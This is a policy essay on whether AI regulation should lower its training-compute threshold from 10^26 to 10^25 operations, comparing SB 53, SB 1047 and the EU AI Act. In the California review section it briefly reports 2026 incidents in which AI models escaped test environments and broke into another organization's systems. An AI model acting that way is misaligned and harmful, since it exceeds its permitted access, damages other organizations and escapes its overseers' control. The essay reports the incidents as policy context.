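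If the bill has a size test, that would resolve much of this concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies the June framework would cover. That list is probably too short, since it omits other large companies that train models, but it is far from including most of Silicon Valley.

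Sacks's claim about what will happen "eventually" is harder to answer. The $500 million revenue threshold rises only with inflation, while revenue from AI has grown much faster, so more companies will pass it each year. The $1 billion spending test could also cover well-funded start-ups before they sell much. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, about twice as many models will be above 10^25 operations as above 10^26. If the agency reviewing the criteria left them unchanged, the law would gradually cover companies further from the frontier, although most of them could afford an evaluator.

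The framework covers developers of models "requiring more than" 10^25 operations, but it doesn't specify whether a company that improves someone else's open-weight model has to count the original training. This matters to the companies Sacks named. If the original training counts, a firm with $500 million in AI revenue could be covered after spending a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning. California avoids this by counting only the compute the developer itself used, and a federal bill could do the same.

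The factor of 100 is weak evidence that 10^25 is too low, because comparing the threshold with the largest training runs makes sense only if the law is meant to follow them. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run, one of the versions that Heim and Koessler discuss, would now be at 10^26 if Sacks's figure is correct, so supporters of that approach would leave the state laws unchanged. But if effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, a threshold 100 times below the largest run covers models as capable as the frontier was about 22 months ago. That is stricter than necessary if defenders need one year to prepare for a new capability, but not strict enough if they need three.

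### How a leading model can use less than 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish and chief science officer Jared Kaplan each disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, writing on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. He thinks better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

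This and Sacks's figure of 10^27 can both be true, because companies differ greatly in how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025. If the largest training run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI projected, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by the time Sacks spoke. Another company may well have trained a model with 10^27 operations while Anthropic matched it with a tenth of the compute or less. Mertens and colleagues found larger differences than that between companies in earlier years.

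Anthropic's statements also allow for exceptions. They refer to "most" models, so a few may have used more than 10^26 operations, and the company could have used a very large unreleased model to help train smaller ones.

The 10^27 figure may also be too high. EconoTimes names no model or source for it, and Kaplan writes that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Claude models took. If they have also overestimated the compute for other companies' models, the gap between 10^25 and the frontier is less than a factor of 100.

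The disclosures matter more to the choice of threshold than the largest run does. The American laws are meant to make developers examine models that could cause catastrophes, but some of the most capable models of 2026 used too little compute to count as frontier models under them. Whatever the value of g, a threshold of 10^26 has already missed models that its supporters would want it to cover.

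But the disclosures don't establish that 10^25 is the right replacement. Anthropic has given only an upper limit on these models' training compute. If the ones that advanced the frontier took about 8 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover them and affect far fewer other models than 10^25 would. If they took 2 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^25 is about right. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the training compute of each model, or by giving it to regulators in confidence.

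Even 10^25 may be too high, since DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with fewer than 5 × 10^24 operations. But DeepSeek-V3.2 came out later, so regulators who had examined Grok 4 would have had some warning of what such a model could do.

### California's review

California was reconsidering its own law at the same time. Governor Newsom had asked experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, to help update the state's AI safety rules. The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18.

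Its main recommendations rely much less on a compute threshold than SB 53 does. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to be able to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI models to design their own successors.

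If the legislature applied those standards to every AI company, a developer could not avoid them by staying under 10^26 operations, or under 10^25. Legislators would probably exempt some small developers, though, so they would again have to decide where to draw the line, and the announcement gives no new number.

The review was partly a response to incidents that SB 53 had handled poorly. The breach at Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organization's systems. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It therefore doesn't require a developer to report a break-in that injures nobody, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

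Lowering the compute threshold would cover smaller models but leave the definition of an incident just as narrow. Anthropic's framework also requires death or injury before a loss of control counts as an incident. The review's recommendation to expand incident reporting addresses the narrow definition more directly than a tenfold cut in the threshold would.

Open-source advocates predicted that heavier duties would follow SB 53's light ones, and the recommended shutdown power supports their prediction. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, and two years later his administration recommended such a requirement. As with SB 1047, a duty that extended to copies on other people's machines would prevent every developer it covered from releasing models openly. These are only recommendations, though, and the legislature could limit the duty to copies the developer controls.

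A week before the review, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer on how to put SB 53 into practice. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma that also applies to the threshold. Acting too early can lock in an ineffective rule, while waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect that evidence and do not want it to be the final regulation of advanced AI.

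On that view, leaving some frontier models outside the reporting rule also keeps the state from learning that its threshold misses capable models, even though the reports are supposed to show whether the rule is working. California learned how little compute many Claude models use because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

### How much of the cut efficiency can explain

If the tenfold cut is meant to correct for better algorithms, its size can be checked with an efficiency index. The index supports dividing the threshold by g^t, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year and t is the number of years from the base date to June 2026, when Anthropic made its proposal. The table calculates t from whole months and uses three estimates of g from research on algorithmic progress.

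| Base date | Months to June 2026 | Cut at g = 3 | Cut at g = 6 | Cut at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order introduces 10^26, October 2023 | 32 | 19 times | 119 times | 464 times |
| Grok 3 becomes the first model above 10^26, February 2025 | 16 | 4.3 times | 11 times | 22 times |
| Newsom signs SB 53, September 2025 | 9 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 5.6 times |
| SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 5 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |

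If we count efficiency gains from the 2023 executive order, a tenfold cut is too small even if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), because the threshold should have fallen to 5.3 × 10^24. At g = 6, it should have fallen to 8.4 × 10^23. If we count from the signing of SB 53 in 2025, the same cut is two to four times too large, and would be right only if efficiency had improved about 22-fold a year, which is above most central estimates. Choosing 2023 instead of 2025 as the starting point changes the answer more than doubling g does.

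Supporters of the earlier date can point out that 10^26 became American policy through an executive order in October 2023 and that state legislators copied it. If the figure represented a level of danger, that level was based on what 10^26 operations could produce with that year's methods. But the order's drafters could only guess what that was, and President Trump revoked the order well before California passed SB 53.

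The signing date is a better choice for a change to California's rule, because legislators selected 10^26 in 2025, after two years of algorithmic progress, and could have selected a lower number. The date also suits an assessment of Anthropic, which accepted 10^26 that same month. New York kept 10^26 when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois adopted it in July, after Anthropic had proposed 10^25.

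Still, legislators who copy a number haven't necessarily judged it to be right. State legislators had a good reason to match each other, since a common threshold makes compliance easier. SB 53's findings also allowed for further legislation on smaller companies. A supporter of 10^25 can argue that the 2025 figure was already out of date when Newsom signed the bill. That may be correct, but then only part of the cut responds to new progress, and the rest fixes an old mistake.

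February 2025 has a practical advantage over the other two dates because, once Grok 3 existed, legislators could see what a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was able to do. From that date, a tenfold cut is almost exactly right at g = 6 and more than twice as large as it should be at g = 3. However, Grok 3 was unusually weak for the compute it used, so an index that started there would treat a rather inefficient model as the standard.

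The cut also looks better if Congress takes time to act. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Counting from the signing of SB 53, progress would justify a tenfold cut by January 2027 at g = 6 and by November 2027 at g = 3. A federal law passed soon with a threshold of 10^25 could therefore be about right by the time it took effect.

With the date that best fits California's law, efficiency gains explain a cut to between 2.6 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The rest of the cut to 10^25 needs another reason. Anthropic's own models give it a fairly good one, since a threshold should cover a model that advances the frontier even if the average developer's methods have improved more slowly. But this argument depends on measured capability, so it supports lowering the threshold only to the level of compute at which such models can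 be shown to exist.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Sacks suspects that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. McCandlish replied that the lower threshold would newly cover more of Anthropic's own models, which the December disclosures clearly confirm. If the new duties were expensive for Anthropic, a lower threshold would be an odd way for it to seek an advantage.

The burden probably wouldn't fall equally. Anthropic already publishes a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and when it endorsed SB 53 it described the bill as making standard practice compulsory. Making this work a legal duty takes away some of the company's freedom and exposes it to penalties, but a competitor that has never done the work would have to hire people to do it. McCandlish's reply shows that Anthropic isn't exempting itself, not that the burden would be equal.

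Still, the details of the proposal fit Sacks's theory poorly. A company trying to hold back start-ups would not normally exempt every developer with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. A threshold of 10^25 operations would also do little against the cheap open-weight models that compete with Claude, because the best-known ones of 2025 fall below it. The largest open-weight models of 2026 may reach it, so the effect on open competitors could grow.

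Anthropic's interests are easier to see in other parts of the leaked draft. The company would have faced one federal regulator instead of several states, and that regulator would have had to win in court before blocking a model. Mowshowitz thinks the wording put Anthropic's business first. His complaint is that the bill is too lenient on the companies it covers, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. The two complaints are compatible, because a law can cover too many developers and still do too little about the dangerous ones.

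Amodei's December statement makes the lower threshold less useful as a bargaining chip. If federal rules serve mainly as a minimum, as he now proposes, Anthropic would accept federal duties starting at 10^25 operations and still have to obey any stricter California law.

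## How to tell an efficiency correction from a change of target

Algorithmic progress can explain only part of a cut to a compute threshold, as with Anthropic's proposal to lower one from 10^26 operations to 10^25. An efficiency correction lowers the threshold just far enough to keep covering models with the same capability. A larger cut changes the target, because the law then covers weaker models than before. Legislators may have good reasons to do that, since their first target may have been too lenient, but they need to justify the change with an argument about danger rather than algorithmic progress.

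Five questions help to tell a correction from a change of target:

1. Did legislators name the capability that the threshold stands for before anyone proposed the cut?
2. Did they publish the base date, and the rate or method of measurement, before the cut?
3. Does the size of the cut match measured progress?
4. Can the threshold also rise if defenses improve or the capability becomes common?
5. Do developers above the threshold have the same duties after the cut as before?

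Safety advocates need the law to name a capability as much as their critics do. They argue that compute is only a proxy for danger, and nobody can correct a proxy without knowing what it stands for. The capability also has to be something a tester can check, such as completing a particular simulated cyberattack. If the law doesn't name one, a regulator can choose the capability afterwards, and the estimate of g depends heavily on that choice.

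Choosing the base date afterwards also leaves a regulator free to choose the size of the cut. Publishing the date early lets people anticipate cuts, which also answers the complaint that cuts pass unnoticed as routine maintenance. Publishing a method for measuring efficiency gains is better than publishing a rate, because errors in a rate compound.

Let M be the factor by which the compute needed for the named capability has fallen since the base date. Efficiency gains justify dividing the threshold by M at most. Suppose a regulator cuts a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 when M is only 4. Efficiency gains justify the cut to 2.5 × 10^25. The further cut to 10^25 is a change of target, which legislators can debate as a new policy.

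The comparison works only if the regulator counts operations the same way before and after. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regular updates to accounting standards as well as to thresholds. That is sensible, but counting more kinds of training tightens the rule even if the threshold stays the same. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is below a 10^26 threshold if the law counts only pre-training, but above it if the law counts both.

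Open-source advocates ask whether the threshold should rise, but the question also follows from the safety argument, because better defenses make the same capability less dangerous. The regulator should have to consider raising the threshold, even if it never does.

The question about duties matters because better algorithms can't justify an audit or a shutdown requirement that the law didn't contain before.

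### SB 1047: from equal performance to significant risk

California's SB 1047 had two quite different rules for updating its threshold. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to have "similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks compared with a model trained with that much "in 2024".

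The second rule adjusted for efficiency without requiring anyone to estimate g, because developers would compare each new model with a 2024 standard. If efficiency has tripled each year since mid-2024 (g = 3), the rule would by now cover models trained with about 7 × 10^24 operations or more. At g = 10, the cutoff would be about 4 × 10^23.

This version does fairly well on the questions about advance notice, because the bill specified the standard and the base year. But the standard would have been hard to apply. No model trained with more than 10^26 operations existed in 2024, so developers would have had to guess such a model's scores from those of smaller models. "In 2024" is also imprecise, because at g = 3 the methods of December are nearly three times as efficient as those of January. General benchmarks also don't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

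The April text also let developers exempt a model that would be less capable than another model that either clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or was already exempt. Each finding that a model was harmless could therefore have led to exemptions for weaker models. But the developer had to certify the exemption under penalty of perjury, with a margin for changes that other people might make to the model, and few open-weight developers would have felt safe doing that.

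Someone who followed the bill through summaries could easily have missed how the equal-performance rule would work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, mentions models with similar performance but omits the year that sets the standard. A campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, also mentions similar capabilities and adds that the covered models would cost over $100 million and be "substantially more powerful than any model that exists today". After two years at g = 3, a developer could match the 2024 standard for about $22 million at late-2026 rental prices. The rule was public, but a reader who remembered the $100 million figure would reasonably think someone had moved the threshold.

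The final text, which the California Legislature passed that August, dropped the comparison with 2024. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the threshold every year to cover models posing a "significant risk" of critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, would have had to approve each change. The text set no base date or rate, and because it tied the threshold to risk instead of a level of performance, the agency could have raised or lowered it.

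Its instructions on evidence were a little one-sided. The agency had to consider how much compute developers had used for covered models that were likely to cause critical harm. Covered models are by definition above the threshold, so this evidence couldn't reveal a dangerous model below it. The agency would have had to learn about such a model from the scientific literature or outside comments.

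The final bill also turned the campaign's $100 million into a legal minimum, which rose with consumer prices. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency could change the compute thresholds but not the monetary ones. Like the cost floor that New York later removed, the minimum would have limited the effect of any cut to the compute thresholds. Legislators kept the promise about cost, but they did so by exempting cheap models, however dangerous.

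The bill's duties changed while the 10^26 figure stayed the same. In April, a "full shutdown" could be read to include copies of a model on anyone's computers, but by August it included only copies the developer controlled. For an open-weight developer, that amendment probably mattered more than a tenfold change in the threshold would have.

### What "state of the art" means for the EU threshold

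Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, on amending the thresholds, combines two aims. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change, but the purpose of a change is for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". As of July 27, 2026, the figure was still the original 10^25, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

If the threshold stood for a fixed capability, only algorithmic improvements would matter, and they would be a reason to lower it. If it stands for the state of the art, algorithmic improvements matter little, and cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. Suppose all developers use the same methods and the largest training run takes F operations. A new model then needs about F operations to match the most advanced one, whatever g has been, because better algorithms improve both models equally. Cheaper hardware raises F because it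 lets developers enlarge their biggest runs.

Algorithmic improvements can still justify lowering the threshold under this aim when developers use different methods. If one company reaches the frontier with a tenth of the compute its rivals use, a threshold based on the rivals' runs will miss one of the most advanced models.

Raising a threshold can change its target just as lowering it can, and governments have mostly pushed to raise thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. That may be good economic policy, but it isn't evidence that models between the old and new thresholds are safe or have fallen behind the state of the art.

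### What "at the frontier" means in California

SB 53 states its aim more clearly. In AGORA's copy, the yearly review is meant to ensure that the definition of a frontier model still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That usually means raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. It can also mean lowering it, since Anthropic has disclosed that some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. California could lower its threshold to cover such models without changing the law's aim.

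An efficiency index would keep SB 53 covering models with the capabilities of 2025's frontier long after the frontier had moved on. In its findings, the legislature left such models to later legislation. Even a perfectly measured index would therefore change the law's target, and legislators who want one should propose it as a new policy.

The California Department of Technology, which carries out the review, must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Both favor a plain number over an estimate of each company's efficiency. The department must also align the definition with any federal one where that fits the law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25, California might lower its threshold to match. Consistency would be a reasonable ground for that cut, but the cut would not be an efficiency correction.

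An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

| Text | What the threshold stands for | Base date | Can the threshold rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 | 2024 | No, but developers can exempt some harmless models |
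| SB 1047, final | Significant risk of critical harms | None | Yes, by regulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The state of the art | None | Yes, by a Commission act |
| SB 53 | The frontier of AI development | None | Yes, by a new law |

None of these laws includes a direct test of whether a capability has become common, though both California bills exclude some harms caused by information that is already public. SB 1047's final text counted information as public if it was available from any source except a covered model or its derivatives, so an open-weight model below the threshold could qualify as a public source. SB 53 applies its exclusion only if people can get the information from something "other than a foundation model", so a capability that spreads through free models gets no easier treatment.

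### When a law doesn't state its aim

Suppose two legislators vote for a threshold of 10^26 operations in a bill that doesn't explain the number. One wants to cover a dangerous capability, and expects the threshold to fall as algorithms improve. The other wants to cover the few companies with the largest training runs, and expects it to rise as those runs grow.

Any decision by the regulator will now look like a broken promise to at least one of the legislators, even if both have been honest. Lowering the threshold would cover companies that the second legislator told voters the law would leave alone, raising it would exempt models that the first thought too dangerous to ignore, and keeping it unchanged would disappoint both. Without a stated purpose to compare the decision with, people attribute it to the regulator's motives, such as hostility to open models or deference to large companies.

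LawAI recommends that legislators include a purpose clause and give the job of updating definitions to a body with enough information and expertise. A purpose clause helps only if it is specific, because one like "ensuring that powerful AI is safe" would fit every decision the regulator could make.

### The same cut in two countries

The numbers in this example are invented. In January 2027, a country adopts a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Its law is meant to cover models that can take over a particular simulated company network, without human help, in at least half of their attempts. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for this ability and publish the results before release. Three developers have models that can do this, trained with between 1.0 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

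Each January, a government institute finds out how little compute three developers have needed to reach the standard and moves the threshold to that level. It also adds to the simulated network any defenses most real companies have installed.

By January 2029, three developers have succeeded with between 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and company defenses haven't changed. The institute cuts the threshold to 10^25. A start-up that is about to publish an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations now has to test it first. The start-up may resent the cost, but it could have foreseen the change and can still publish the weights.

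A year later, most companies have better defenses. The least compute used to train a model that can defeat the updated network is now 4 × 10^25 operations, so the institute raises the threshold to that figure. The start-up can release another model of the same size without the test. The cut in 2029 passes all five tests.

A second country also adopts 10^26 in January 2027 and cuts it to 10^25 in January 2029, and the same developers sell the same models there. But its law covers "the most powerful AI systems", and its sponsors said it would affect a handful of companies. The regulator explains the cut by citing better algorithms but names no capability, and the law has no procedure for raising the threshold. The regulator could have used published estimates of g to defend a fourfold cut (two years at g = 2) or a 400-fold one (two years at g = 20). The regulator also adds a duty to withdraw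 any model on request, including copies that other people have downloaded.

The second country's threshold may happen to be at the right level for cyberattacks. But its regulator has extended the law to developers whom the sponsors said it would leave alone, and has made it impossible for the start-up to publish its weights lawfully. Algorithmic progress doesn't justify the new duty, and because the regulator hasn't named a capability, nobody can tell how much of the threshold cut that progress justifies.

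### A published index can still end in a ban

Open-source advocates can object that a law could pass all of these tests and still eliminate open models. Suppose the first country's law had included the withdrawal duty from the start. If no open-weight developer was training above 10^26 operations in 2027, few people would have opposed it. By 2029 it would have blocked the start-up's release, even though the duty's wording hadn't changed and the institute had measured everything correctly.

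Ordinary duties also become heavier as the threshold falls, because the cost of compliance doesn't fall with it. At late-2026 rental prices, an audit costing $1 million would add about 0.5 percent to the compute cost of a 10^26 run, 5 percent at 10^25 and more than 50 percent at 10^24. The index also sets no lower limit on the threshold, so it could pass every yearly check while extending the law to small laboratories and hobbyists.

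This objection is largely right. Advance notice doesn't make a ban acceptable to the people it stops, and the power to raise the threshold helps them only if defenses improve or regulators accept that the capability has become common. Legislators should ask at the outset whether an open-weight developer could meet the duties at the lowest threshold the index is likely to reach. If not, they should defend the law as a future ban on open models above that level of capability.

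### Demands for proof can freeze the threshold

Safety advocates worry, by contrast, that a company benefiting from a high threshold can delay a correction by withholding its compute figures or disputing every measurement. If g is 10, a dispute that lasts a year leaves the threshold ten times too high. Waiting until three developers have reached a dangerous capability may also give one of them time to publish the weights.

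Even without such tests, regulators have been slow to update thresholds. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 threshold, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. The California Department of Technology reviews only public comments it received before June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute its models used. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the legislature would still have to act on them.

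Better information would shorten these delays. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, well before a model exists. They also suggest regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

Legislators could also set a modest default rate for lowering the threshold, such as threefold a year, that applies whenever the institute's measurement is late or in dispute. The institute would correct the threshold up or down once it had the data, and a company could no longer keep the old threshold in place just by withholding its figures. Some harmless models would need tests in the meantime, which is a small burden, but if the threshold triggered a ban instead of tests, a default cut could stop a harmless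 model's release for as long as the dispute lasted.
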